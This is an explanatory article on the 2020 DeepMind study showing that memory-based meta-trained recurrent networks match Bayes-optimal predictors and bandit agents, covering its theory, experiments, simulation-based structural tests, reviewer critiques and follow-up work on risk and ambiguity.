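# "Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents": the 2020 DeepMind study by Mikulik and colleagues

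## Why training on many tasks should produce Bayesian behaviour

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) studies what neural networks learn when they are trained on many related tasks instead of one. Vladimir Mikulik, Pedro Ortega and five colleagues wrote it at DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, and published it at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They asked whether such a network, once trained, predicts and chooses as an ideal Bayesian statistician would, and whether its internal workings also match that statistician's calculations. They expected both because of a theoretical report, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), by Ortega, Wang and colleagues, which shares four authors with the later study.

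An agent trained on a broad class of mazes has to learn how to explore mazes it has never seen, instead of the single route it would learn if it trained in only one maze. Memory-based meta-learning is a way to train this general skill. Each round of training clears the network's memory, draws a task at random from a fixed collection, runs the network on some data from that task, and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors. The weights stay fixed after training, so if the network still improves during a new task, the improvement must come from its memory.

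For memory, the 2020 study uses a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its state, from each step to the next. At each step, it uses the current input and the previous state to compute an output, such as a prediction, and a new state. The network uses an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a standard type of recurrent layer. "Meta-learner" refers to the whole trained network.

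*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) illustrates Bayesian prediction with a biologist who has found a new insect species. Three specimens measure 16, 12 and 15 cm, and the biologist wants to predict the length of the next. Suppose the biologist knows that average lengths vary across species around 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and that individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The distribution of average lengths across species is the prior. Bayes' rule combines it with the three measurements to give the posterior, a revised set of probabilities for this species' average. The posterior centres on about 13.8 cm, slightly below the specimens' mean of 14.3 cm, because the prior pulls it towards 10 cm. To predict the next insect's length, the biologist averages the predictions for every possible species average,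 weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution.

Whether this is the best possible prediction depends on the prior. Binz and colleagues point out that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all conceivable problems, so "optimal" has meaning only relative to an assumption about which problems come up. In meta-learning, that assumption comes from the collection of training tasks. A Bayes-optimal agent achieves the lowest expected loss, or the highest expected reward, when tasks arrive with the same probabilities as in training.

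### From average loss to Bayes' rule

Ortega and colleagues begin with prediction, where a network receives a sequence one symbol at a time and assigns probabilities to the next symbol. The network is trained with the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the symbol that then appeared. This loss is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. The log-loss summed over a whole sequence x is −log π(x), where π(x) is the product of the probabilities the network assigned to the successive symbols.

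Write P(θ) for the probability that training draws task θ, and P(x | θ) for the probability that this task then produces the sequence x. Training tries to lower the average loss over both draws:

Σ P(θ) Σ P(x | θ) [−log π(x)]

Here the outer sum runs over tasks and the inner one over sequences. The bracket contains x but no θ, because the network is not given the task and its loss can depend on the task only through the data. The double sum therefore reduces to a single one, −Σ P(x) log π(x), where P(x) = Σ P(θ) P(x | θ) is the mixture of all the tasks, each weighted by how often training draws it. This single sum is the cross-entropy between the mixture and the network's predictions.

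The mixture P is the unique predictor that minimises the expected loss, as Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) show in one line in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. Subtracting the mixture's own expected loss from that of a predictor π leaves Σ P(x) log [P(x) / π(x)], the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. By Gibbs' inequality, this is never negative and is zero only when π and P are the same.

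A mixture looks like a static average, and one might expect it to give the same bland forecast whatever the data. It does not, because a predictor has to give the probability of the next symbol in the light of the earlier ones. Conditioning the mixture on the past gives

P(next | past) = Σ P(θ | past) P(next | θ, past)

and this is the posterior predictive distribution. The weights on the tasks are no longer the prior probabilities P(θ) but the posterior ones, P(θ | past), which shift with every observation. So Bayes' rule comes in as a property of the mixture, and nobody has to program it.

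Training also avoids computing the sums exactly, by drawing tasks, generating sequences from them and averaging the loss. Among sampled sequences with the same past, the frequencies of the next symbol match the posterior predictive probabilities, up to sampling error. A network that fits these frequencies therefore fits the Bayesian answer. Ortega and colleagues call the outcome "amortized" inference. The heavy computation happens once, during training, and each later prediction takes a single pass through the network.

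### Two coins

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that lands heads 20% of the time. Before the first toss, the best forecast for heads is 50%. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 start with a head, 400 from the first coin and 100 from the second. A second head follows in about 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, which is 340 out of 500, or 68%. Bayes' rule gives the same number, because after one head the first coin has probability 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

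Training with log-loss leads a network to forecast 68% after a first head, even though the loss makes no reference to coins. A network that always forecast 80% at this point, as though one toss had identified the coin, would have an average loss of 0.667 on its next prediction (in natural logarithms). A network that stayed at 50% would have a loss of 0.693. A forecast of 68% gives 0.627, the lowest possible average loss. The best forecast rises to 76% after a second head, or returns to 50% if the second toss is a tail.

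*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, a review of this line of work by Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), restates a bound on a Bayesian predictor's total excess loss: it is at most the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the true task. In the coin example that probability is one half, so over a sequence of any length the predictor loses at most one bit more than a predictor given the coin's identity from the start.

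The prior ends up in the network's weights, and data that pass through the memory cannot always undo it. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained networks on coins whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then tried to adapt them to the pair of coins above. They searched for a short opening input that would put the network into the right state, but none worked, even when the input could be arbitrary numbers instead of heads and tails. Further training of the weights did work. The theory explains why no sequence of heads and tails was enough. Coin tosses can only narrow a uniform belief to a single peak, but the two-coin problem requires a belief with two peaks.

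### What the memory has to hold

The argument so far is about the network's outputs, which it could in principle compute in any way. Ortega and colleagues also claim that the network's memory comes to work as a running summary of the evidence.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues prove that a model without any memory of earlier symbols cannot in general match the mixture, however large the model is. With the two coins, such a model could do no better than predict 50% at every step. The memory only has to hold a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the best prediction.

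A coin of unknown bias makes a good example. Let every bias between 0 and 1 be equally likely beforehand. The posterior predictive probability of heads is then

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

which is 1/2 at the start and 3/5 after two heads and a tail. Only the two counts enter the formula. Head-then-tail and tail-then-head lead to the same counts, so an ideal predictor can treat them as one state. If one draws the states as points and the tosses as arrows between them, the paths fan out from a single starting point and keep meeting again, and the drawing is a lattice. After ten tosses there are 1,024 possible histories but only 11 states.

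The states the predictor needs depend on the task distribution. For the two coins with biases of 80% and 20%, it needs only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails. After two heads and a tail, it therefore gives the next flip a 68% chance of heads, the same as after a single head, whereas a uniform prior would give 60%.

Computer scientists call such a system a state machine, which takes its current state and an input and returns an output and a next state. A recurrent network with fixed weights and a fixed starting state is also a state machine. We can therefore ask whether the ideal machine, which stores counts, and the trained network, which stores a list of numbers, have the same structure.

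In one illustration from the 2019 report, Ortega and colleagues trained a predictor with 20 LSTM cells on coin tosses, using 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten tosses long. They then recorded its memory states and projected them onto the two directions in which the states varied most. The resulting plot closely resembles the theoretical lattice, but this evidence is only suggestive because it rests on one small network and a comparison by eye. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues later saw much the same pattern in a larger LSTM trained on sequences of 100 tosses. One of the two main directions corresponded to the number of tosses and the other to the ratio of heads to tails, which together determine both counts.

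The structural claim has a gap, because training does not force the network's states to be minimal, that is, to keep nothing beyond what the best prediction needs. The loss depends only on predictions, so a network that stored head-then-tail and tail-then-head as two separate states, and gave the same forecast from each, would score exactly as well as one that merged them. Ortega and colleagues themselves note in their report that trained networks often fall short of minimality, and that training runs from different random starting weights can produce different state machines. One should therefore expect a trained network to contain some sufficient summary, but not necessarily the minimal lattice.

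### When the network also acts

In a decision task, unlike a prediction task, the network's actions determine what data it sees. The simplest case is the bandit task, in which the network repeatedly chooses between levers whose average payouts are unknown, and pulling one lever reveals nothing about the others. To play well, it has to weigh pulling the lever that looks best now against trying another a few more times to learn more about its payout.

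The same principle applies to agents. The average reward over sampled tasks estimates the quantity that a Bayes-optimal agent maximises, so a policy that maximises that quantity is Bayes-optimal. Training an agent is harder because it should learn from the sequences that the best policy would generate, and that policy is unknown at the start. A predictor can learn from sequences that the tasks generate. Ortega and colleagues therefore interleave averaging over the hidden tasks, as before, with improving the policy. Their network estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward to expect from then on. At first it acts almost at random, but as training proceeds it chooses the actions with higher estimates more consistently. The targets it learns from keep changing, because the value of an action depends on how well the agent will act later.

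The resulting Bayes-optimal agent chooses the action with the highest expected total reward over the remaining steps, including the benefit of what the action will reveal. This is easy to confuse with Thompson sampling, a popular strategy that requires much less computation. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) defines that strategy as choosing each action with the probability, given the data so far, that it is the best one.

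*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the choice of exploration strategy can matter. An agent has to find a goal in an unknown cell of a small grid. The Bayes-optimal strategy searches the candidate cells systematically. The Thompson-style strategy guesses a cell, walks straight to it and then guesses again, so it keeps crossing cells it has already searched. The agent gets several attempts at the same grid, each 15 steps long. The Bayes-optimal strategy does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start by the second attempt, while the Thompson-style strategy needs six attempts to reach that level.

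Ortega and colleagues also give a training method for Thompson sampling. It reduces to the prediction case, with an expert's actions in place of the next symbol, but it requires an expert who already knows the best policy for every training task. The Bayes-optimal method needs no expert but is much harder to carry out. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that recurrent agents in general can in principle learn to act Bayes-optimally, because the history they receive is enough to work out the right beliefs, but that they may struggle in practice when good exploration takes many steps and looks very different from ordinary reward-seeking.

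### The conditions

The derivation describes the best possible network, and a real network matches it only under certain conditions. The network must be able to represent the optimal predictor or policy, including having enough memory for the states it needs. Binz and colleagues consider this the lesser worry because sufficiently wide neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

The memory must also start each task in the same state. If it carried traces of the last task into the next, the network would not begin from the prior. Clearing the memory before each task prevents this, but Mikulik and colleagues also argue that a limited memory that keeps returning to one state could meet the condition without anyone planning it.

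The remaining condition is that training reaches the optimum, which the theory does little to establish. Ortega and colleagues call this "a very strong assumption" and list what it depends on: the type of network, the optimiser, the memory capacity and the complexity of the tasks. Even then, they expect a close match only on the more probable sequences, and say that behaviour on sequences longer than those in training depends on the network's ability to generalise. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees that gradient-based training finds the Bayesian solution. Mikulik and colleagues therefore tested whether it does by experiment, using fourteen small tasks for which they could compute the Bayes-optimal answer.

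## Evidence from predictions, choices and rewards

Mikulik and colleagues chose ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks. Each prediction task uses a prior that is "conjugate" to its data distribution, meaning that the posterior always has the same mathematical form as the prior. A few numbers are then a sufficient statistic, and each observation updates them by simple arithmetic. For Gaussian (bell-curve) data, these numbers are a mean and a precision, which is one divided by the variance. If the current belief has mean m and precision p, an observation x with precision τ moves the mean to (pm + τx) / (p + τ).

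| Data | What the network has to infer | Prior in each task |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses (Bernoulli) | chance of heads | Beta(1, 1); Beta(0.5, 0.5); Beta(1, 5) |
| Three-way outcomes (categorical) | three probabilities | Dirichlet(1, 1, 1); Dirichlet(1, 1, 0.1); Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Exponential | rate | Gamma(1, 0.5); Gamma(5, 1) |
| Gaussian | mean | Normal(0, 1); Normal(1, 1) |
| Bandit with win-or-lose payouts | each lever's chance of winning | Beta(1, 1) for both levers; Beta(2, 1) and Beta(1, 2) |
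| Bandit with Gaussian payouts | each lever's mean payout | Normal(0, 1) for both levers; Normal(0, 0.1) for both |

The best forecast depends heavily on the prior. Beta(1, 1) makes every coin bias equally likely, Beta(0.5, 0.5) favours strongly biased coins, and Beta(1, 5) favours coins that mostly land tails. After one head, the best forecast for another is 67% under Beta(1, 1), 75% under Beta(0.5, 0.5) and 29% under Beta(1, 5). Networks trained on these three tasks therefore have to learn different rules for making forecasts from the same sequence of tosses.

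Each episode is one run through one sampled task and lasts 20 steps. Each network has a layer that encodes the input, an LSTM layer and a layer that decodes the output, all 32 units wide for prediction and 256 for bandits. An LSTM carries two numbers per unit from step to step, so the state consists of 64 or 512 numbers. A width of 3 would in principle be enough for the prediction tasks, but the smallest networks learned slowly and erratically in preliminary trials.

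The prediction networks trained on the log-loss for 10 million steps. The bandit networks trained for 100 million steps with Impala, an algorithm that adjusts action probabilities to increase reward. Their objective discounted rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, so a win at step 20 counted about 38% as much as a win at step 1.

### Measuring the distance from the optimum

The researchers compare predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They give the network and the ideal predictor the same observations and, at each step, compute the divergence of the network's forecast from the ideal one. They add up the 20 values from each episode and average the sums over 500 episodes. If the ideal forecast for heads is 2/3, a forecast of 65% adds about 0.0006 to the sum, and a forecast of 50% adds about 0.057.

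The average of this sum is the network's excess log-loss, so for the prediction tasks the behavioural test shows whether the optimisation succeeded. The theory does not settle that question, which is narrower than whether the network reasons like a Bayesian.

Bandit tasks need a different measure because two optimal agents can choose differently. Before the first pull of two levers with the same prior, both choices are equally good. The benchmark agent picks one with certainty, while a network might pick each half the time, and comparing action probabilities would count this difference as an error. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compare the two agents' total rewards, averaging the difference over episodes and taking its absolute value. To reduce noise, they score each pull by the lever's true average reward, which the agents do not know.

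Earnings barely reflect mistakes between nearly equal levers, because a wrong pull then loses very little reward. Jacko's 2019 survey, *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, recounts a 1972 theorem that, for win-or-lose levers without discounting, an optimal player never leaves a lever straight after a win. A network that occasionally broke this rule on similar levers would still earn nearly as much as an optimal player.

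### What the trained networks did

For each task, the researchers trained ten networks from different random starting weights and found their behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the Bayes-optimal agents. In an example with three possible outcomes, the two agents' forecasts are almost identical and approach the true probabilities together. In a bandit example, regret, the reward lost by not always pulling the better lever, grows at essentially the same rate for both agents.

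These examples run for 30 steps, although training episodes lasted only 20. From step 21 on, the network receives more evidence than it ever did in training, and its behaviour stays close to the benchmark. The researchers also ran networks for up to 1,000 steps. They reported that the learned solutions generalised surprisingly well and that they could not yet explain why, either theoretically or experimentally.

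A further experiment replaced the LSTM with a feedforward network, which has no memory and sees only a fixed window of recent steps. Suppose a coin whose bias was drawn from a uniform prior has landed heads ten times in a row. The best forecast for another head is 92%, but a predictor that sees only the last three tosses can do no better than 80%. Short windows hurt performance badly, which shows that a network cannot score well on these tasks without keeping track of the evidence.

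When the window covered the whole episode, performance recovered almost completely on the three-way outcomes and the more precise Gaussian data. On some other tasks, it levelled off below the LSTM's. Missing evidence cannot explain the remaining gap, because a network with a full-length window has all the information the ideal predictor has. The right rule was probably harder for this kind of network to learn. If so, training can miss the Bayesian solution even when the tasks are this small and the network has access to all the data.

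### Do all runs end at the same place?

At regular checkpoints during training, Mikulik and colleagues also measured how far a network was from the optimum at each step of the episode. The network came close to optimal on some parts of the episode earlier than on others.

They then compared the ten runs with one another and with the Bayes-optimal agent. They measured distance by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for predictions and by the difference in regret for bandits. They used these distances to draw a map that places similar behaviours close together. The runs spread out early in training and then converged on the Bayes-optimal agent along similar paths.

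From this, Mikulik and colleagues conclude that Bayes-optimal policies are fixed points of training, meaning that further training leaves them unchanged. For prediction, this follows from the theory. When the expected loss is as low as possible, no small change to the weights can reduce it, so training doesn't change the weights on average. A direct test would start with a network that already behaves optimally and check that it continues to do so during further training. The ten runs instead provide evidence that ordinary training reaches optimal behaviour from random starting weights.

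Ten successful runs on a task don't rule out that training sometimes settles on a different solution. If a quarter of all runs did so, ten in a row would still succeed about 6% of the time. The same result across many tasks makes such a high failure rate unlikely, but all the runs for a given kind of task used the same architecture and training settings.

### Is the bandit benchmark really optimal?

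The ideal predictors follow exact formulas, but the bandit benchmark is less reliable. Mikulik and colleagues define the optimal player by a calculation that works backwards from the end of the episode, when there is nothing left to earn. At each earlier step, the value of a lever is its expected payout now plus 0.95 times the expected value of the best choice afterwards, given what the pull reveals. They considered the naive calculation intractable and used Gittins indices instead.

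A Gittins index is a number calculated for one lever. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains it as the price per round that a rational learner would pay to play the lever, with the freedom to stop at any point. The player always pulls the lever with the highest index. This saves a lot of computation because each lever's index doesn't depend on the other levers.

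In 1979, John Gittins proved that the rule is exactly optimal when the game never ends and the value of future rewards shrinks by a constant factor per step. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents the indices as an efficient solution for endless discounted games. For games of fixed length, it describes the backward calculation as optimal but intractable, because the number of possible records of wins and losses grows quickly with the number of steps and levers. Episodes in the 2020 study always last 20 steps, so Gittins' proof does not cover them.

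Even when adapted to a fixed number of remaining rounds, the index rule is not exactly optimal. Lattimore gives a counterexample with two Gaussian levers and only two pulls. The first lever has an expected payout of 0 and the greater uncertainty, so there is more to learn from pulling it. The index rule chooses the second lever once that lever's expected payout exceeds about 0.082, but the optimal player does so only above about 0.116. Between those values, the index rule's choice lowers expected reward by at most about 0.035, when a single payout varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1.

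Losses are also small in larger simulations. In *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, Kaufmann (2016) compared the adapted rule with the exact optimum for two win-or-lose levers and up to 70 pulls, and found that the rule was a good approximation. Lattimore found the two strategies "almost indistinguishable, at least for two arms and small horizons".

Mikulik and colleagues do not say whether they adapted their indices to the 20-step limit. If they did, their benchmark is optimal for most practical purposes. If they did not, it explores too much towards the end of an episode, because the index of an unfamiliar lever still includes the value of information that could be used only after the episode is over. A network trained on 20-step episodes could learn to avoid this and collect more reward than the benchmark. The measure would not show this, because it ignores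 the sign of the difference, so a network that beats the benchmark looks the same as one that falls short by the same amount. The measure also adds up rewards without the 0.95 discount, so even a player that is optimal under the training objective may not have the highest total.

The optimal strategy could be computed exactly, at least for the win-or-lose levers. With two levers and 20 pulls, a player can face only 8,855 different records of wins and losses before a pull. Jacko notes that Steck ran the backward calculation on a Univac 1105 in 1964, with the same discount factor of 0.95 and a cut-off at 25 pulls. Software from 2019 solves the undiscounted problem for 60 pulls in about four milliseconds. For two Gaussian levers, Lattimore could compute the optimal strategy with reasonable accuracy even for 2,000 pulls.

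None of this applies to the ten prediction tasks. For the four bandit tasks, the evidence shows that the networks earn about as much reward as a player that is probably close to optimal, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title makes.

### Objections about significance

The paper's four anonymous NeurIPS reviewers largely accepted the results but argued about how much they matter. One found the outcome unsurprising because training can find the best policy if the set of possible policies includes it and training rewards exactly what makes it best. Another asked why anyone would expect a different result on such simple problems, and wanted the researchers to set out rival hypotheses and try to rule them out.

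The researchers replied that the match in behaviour was to be expected, but that theory does not establish how a trained network organises its memory. This is a fair distinction, though it means that the behavioural results mainly confirm a prediction. They are valuable because they show that ordinary gradient-based training met the theory's conditions in fourteen cases.

The first reviewer also called the number of training runs needed to fit such simple functions "eye-watering", and thought this inefficiency might be the paper's most surprising result. The researchers replied that efficiency was not their main concern and that the networks had converged after between a tenth and a thousandth of the full training, which they agreed was still inefficient. The exact solution here takes only four milliseconds, but meta-learning is meant for problems where no exact solution is available.

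The fourteen tasks cannot show whether it works on those problems. The meta-reviewer, who summed up the reviews for the conference, recommended accepting the paper but doubted that analytically solvable tasks have much in common with "problems of real significance". The first reviewer was doubtful because the best choice in a two-lever bandit depends on the evidence in a smooth and simple way, while in chess or Go it does not. Programs for those games therefore search ahead through possible moves, which the recurrent networks in the study had no means of doing.

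The paper's wording moved part of the way towards the critics' view. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, the results suggest that meta-learning "is a general technique" for approximating Bayes-optimal agents, even where nobody has a workable exact model. In another version, it "might serve as" one. In the body, Mikulik and colleagues limit the conclusion to cases that meet the theory's conditions on capacity and convergence, and leave open what kind of suboptimal solution appears otherwise.

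### Training agents to be cautious

A Bayes-optimal agent maximizes only its average reward, so it is indifferent between a sure payout of zero and an even chance of winning or losing one. It also treats its estimate of unknown odds as it would known odds. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) asked how to change meta-training so that agents respond to risk, where the odds are known but the outcome is not, and to ambiguity, where the odds themselves are unknown. Four of the 2020 study's seven authors co-wrote the paper.

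Mikulik and colleagues made agents sensitive to risk by changing the probabilities of outcomes during training while leaving the rewards unchanged. The simulator multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(βV), where V is the agent's current estimate of how good the outcome is, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A negative β makes bad outcomes more frequent. For example, if an urn holds five green marbles worth +1 and five red ones worth −1, an agent trained with β = −1 draws green about 12% of the time in training instead of 50%, and the urn's average payout falls from 0 to about −0.76. An urn of identical marbles keeps its value because it has only one possible outcome. For small β, the value the agent learns is roughly the mean payout plus β times its variance.

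The trained agents then chose between ten white marbles, worth nothing, and an urn with one of 66 mixtures of white, green and red marbles. They could see the contents of both. At β = −1 they mostly took the white marbles, and at higher values of β they chose the urn more often. At β = 0, which is ordinary meta-training, the agents almost, but not completely, ignored risk, even though the choice required no exploration. Grau-Moya and colleagues suspect that the cause is either noise in gradient-based training or the learning method's known tendency to overestimate values.

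The risk-averse agents are consistent with the 2019 theory. They adapted to the loaded urns used in training, and their caution reduces their reward only when the urns are fair. Memory-based meta-learning therefore leads to behaviour that is Bayes-optimal for the training experience, and whoever designs that experience can make an agent risk-averse or risk-seeking without changing how it is rewarded.

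Avoiding ambiguity is harder to explain in Bayesian terms. Suppose drawing a green ball brings a reward and drawing a red one brings a penalty, and an agent avoids an urn of unknown contents because it believes the urn holds few green balls. If the two colours then swap payoffs, the same belief should make the urn attractive. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people still avoid it, which no single prior can explain.

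Grau-Moya and colleagues built agents that can behave this way by training an ensemble of 20 networks on urns containing marbles of certain colours. The networks' value estimates agree for those colours but differ for new ones, so disagreement signals novelty. Another network receives only the average and spread of these estimates. It learns how to respond to disagreement from urns that also contain blue marbles, which were not in the ensemble's training. The final test used yellow marbles, which were new to every part of the system. Agents trained with blue marbles that brought losses avoided urns with many yellow marbles, while those trained with blue marbles that brought gains preferred such urns.

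The same approach worked in a small grid world, where agents had 80 steps to collect marbles. Agents with bad experience of novelty picked up fewer marbles of an unknown colour than agents with good experience did. They also collected slightly fewer green marbles, which they knew were valuable, because avoiding the unknown ones made collecting harder.

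## Evidence from inside the network

Two networks can compute the same predictions in different ways. One might keep a running count of heads and tails, while the other stores every toss in order and calculates each prediction from the full record. Because tests of predictions and rewards cannot detect this difference, Mikulik and colleagues adapted a relation called simulation from theoretical computer science to check whether trained networks keep track of evidence the way the Bayes-optimal agent does.

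### Simulation between state machines

A state machine M simulates another machine N if a fixed translation maps every state of N to a state of M and meets two conditions. First, translating each state in any run of N gives a valid run of M on the same inputs. Second, for any input, M gives the same output from the translated state as N gives from the original. Two machines are computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

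Suppose N is a recorder that stores the whole sequence of tosses, M is a counter that stores only the total heads and tails, and both make the ideal forecast. Counting the heads and tails translates the recorder's states into the counter's. For example, HTH and THH (H for heads, T for tails) both become "two heads, one tail". One more head takes the recorder to HTHH or THHH, which both translate to "three heads, one tail", and the counter moves to that same state. The forecasts also agree, so the counter simulates the recorder.

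The recorder cannot simulate the counter, because a translation would have to assign a single recorded sequence to the counter's state "two heads, one tail". That sequence would have to be HTH after heads, tails, heads, but THH after tails, heads, heads. A machine with surplus states can therefore be translated into one without them, but translation in the other direction is impossible.

### The approximate version

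The test has to be looser for real networks, because their states are lists of real numbers and nobody can check every possible run. Mikulik and colleagues start by giving both agents the same inputs. In the bandit tasks, the trained network plays, and the Bayes-optimal agent receives its choices and the resulting payouts.

They then reduce the network's state to its leading principal components, the directions in which it varies most. They keep two to four components, matching the number of values in the Bayes-optimal agent's sufficient statistic, and rescale them to equal variance. They train a small feedforward network with three hidden layers on 500 episodes to translate one agent's states into the other's, and compute the scores on another 500.

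State dissimilarity is the mean squared error between the translated states and the states the target agent reaches on the same inputs. Output dissimilarity compares the original agent's outputs with those the target agent produces from the translated states. Like the behavioural tests, it measures the divergence between forecasts for the prediction tasks and the difference in reward for the bandits.

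To get an output from a translated Bayesian state, the researchers had to implant that state in the network. The translation supplies only the leading components, so they set the others to their average values over 500 episodes.

### A match in one direction

The table gives median scores over ten training runs for five of the fourteen tasks. Each cell shows the score before and after training, and lower is better. Output scores for prediction and bandit tasks are in different units.

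| Task | Network to Bayes: states | Network to Bayes: outputs | Bayes to network: states | Bayes to network: outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, Beta(1, 1) | 0.343 → 0.031 | 0.162 → 0.0006 | 0.209 → 0.015 | 0.152 → 0.030 |
| Coin, Beta(1, 5) | 0.445 → 0.023 | 0.419 → 0.0002 | 0.326 → 0.010 | 0.289 → 0.156 |
| Three-way outcomes, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) | 0.091 → 0.014 | 0.194 → 0.001 | 0.085 → 0.005 | 0.176 → 0.010 |
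| Win-or-lose bandit, Beta(1, 1) | 0.036 → 0.023 | 0.114 → 0.002 | 0.061 → 0.021 | 0.045 → 0.104 |
| Gaussian bandit, Normal(0, 1) | 0.061 → 0.038 | 0.419 → 0.011 | 0.052 → 0.018 | 0.438 → 0.430 |

After training, the network's states map well to those of the Bayes-optimal agent, and the outputs from the mapped states agree almost perfectly with the network's own. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore simulates the meta-learner. When Bayesian states are mapped to network states, the states still match closely, but the outputs often do not. For coins with a Beta(1, 5) prior, the output error is several hundred times as large as in the first direction.

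The bandit results are worse. Training did not clearly reduce the output error of the Bayes-to-network translation on any of the four bandit tasks. In the Gaussian task shown here, the trained network with implanted states falls 0.430 short of the optimal reward, about as much as an untrained network playing by itself (0.415). Mikulik and colleagues write that the meta-learner does "not always simulate the Bayes-optimal with high accuracy", which understates these errors.

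Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the cause is surplus states in the network. The Bayes-optimal agent is in the same state after HTH and THH, but the network may have a separate state for each. The 2019 theory allowed for a memory with more states than necessary.

Another possible cause of the output error is the implanting procedure itself, although this is an inference from the scores and not a finding of the study. If the surplus states differed much in their leading components, the translation could not predict those components accurately and the state error would be large, but in the Gaussian bandit it is only 0.018. The problem therefore probably involves the remaining components, which account for between 3% and 12% of the variation in trained networks, depending on the task. Setting them to their averages may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself, or erase small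 differences on which its choices depend. Any output error produced this way would be weak evidence about how the network organises its memory.

The amount of discarded variation does not show how much its loss affects the outputs. The Beta(1, 5) coin task loses only 4%, the least of the three coin tasks, yet has the largest output error. A direct control would average out the same components in the network's own states, without any translation, and measure how much its outputs change.

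### Why one score is not enough

Untrained networks can also have low state errors. In the win-or-lose bandit shown above, the network-to-Bayes state error was 0.036 before training and fell only to 0.023. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect". A large recurrent network with random weights tends to produce a different sequence of memory states for each history of inputs, so its memory holds a detailed record of those inputs even without training. A flexible translation can extract the counts from that record.

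The output score rules out the untrained network, because its choices are poor however much information it stores. But a network that kept a complete record and used it perfectly would pass both network-to-Bayes tests, since the counts could be recovered and the outputs would agree. Only the Bayes-to-network translation can show that such a network stores more than it needs. Equivalence therefore requires low scores on both measures in both directions.

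The share of variation in the leading components cannot replace these tests, because it was already between 93% and 98% before training. A network's states can lie close to a few dimensions even if it has not learned the structure of its task.

### Does the translation do the work?

One reviewer of the paper could not tell whether the structural match came from the trained networks or from the flexibility of the translation between agents, and suggested analysing an agent with limited memory as a comparison. The researchers replied that reducing the state to a few components restricts the translation, and that even a flexible translation cannot turn one state into two. The reviewer accepted this and raised the paper's score. The point about splitting states is correct, but it explains why the Bayes-to-network direction fails. The reviewer's doubt applies more to the opposite direction, which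 succeeds and where flexibility can help. The researchers added memory-limited agents, but these do not resolve the doubt because the paper reports their performance and not their structural scores.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently flexible map can match a network to any algorithm for the task it solves. One condition is that the network's internal states lose no information about the input. To test for a match, they transplant part of the internal state from one input's run into another's and check whether the output changes as it would if the network ran the algorithm. With flexible maps, small networks with random weights passed this test more than 80% of the time, and language models with random weights passed it every time on a task that requires working out which of two people receives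 something.

The 2020 study is less exposed to this problem. It trained its translation only to match states, not to produce the right outputs, and scored it on new episodes. Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. On the coin tasks, the same kind of translation also gave much larger state errors for untrained networks, so its flexibility alone did not produce the match there.

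A stricter test would allow only linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes linear decoding as a reasonable guide to what the rest of a system can easily read out. But it also gives the example of small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose representations are clearly non-linear. A linear test could therefore miss structure that a network uses.

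Another reviewer focused on the direction that failed. The networks might have picked up accidental patterns in the training data, and the resulting differences in memory might make them behave differently from the Bayes-optimal agent on new tasks. Running the networks for up to 1,000 steps does not test this, because the tasks still come from the training distribution. A separate question was whether it mattered which agent generated the bandit data. When the Bayes-optimal agent played instead of the network, the numbers changed slightly but the conclusions stayed the same.

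### Harder tasks and an added prediction objective

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL*, applied the method to six classes of decision task. Two were the ordinary two-lever bandit and a version in which the chances of winning change over time. In the Tiger task, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a treasure with a reward of 10 and the other a tiger with a penalty of 100. The agent can take a penalty of 1 to listen for a hint, which is correct 70% or 80% of the time. In the dynamic Tiger task, the tiger also has a 10% chance of changing sides at each step, so old hints become less reliable. The other tasks were an "oracle" bandit and one in which the agent moves a cart and must discover which end of a track is the goal.

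The Bayes-optimal agent in these tasks tracks a belief state, the probabilities it assigns to whatever is hidden, such as the tiger's position. Kuo and colleagues looked for this belief state in two kinds of network. Both have a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a narrow "bottleneck" layer of 4 to 16 units. In the ordinary meta-learner, all layers learn from reward. In the predictive version, the recurrent and bottleneck layers learn only to predict the next observation and reward, and a separate part learns from reward how to choose actions using the bottleneck's activations.

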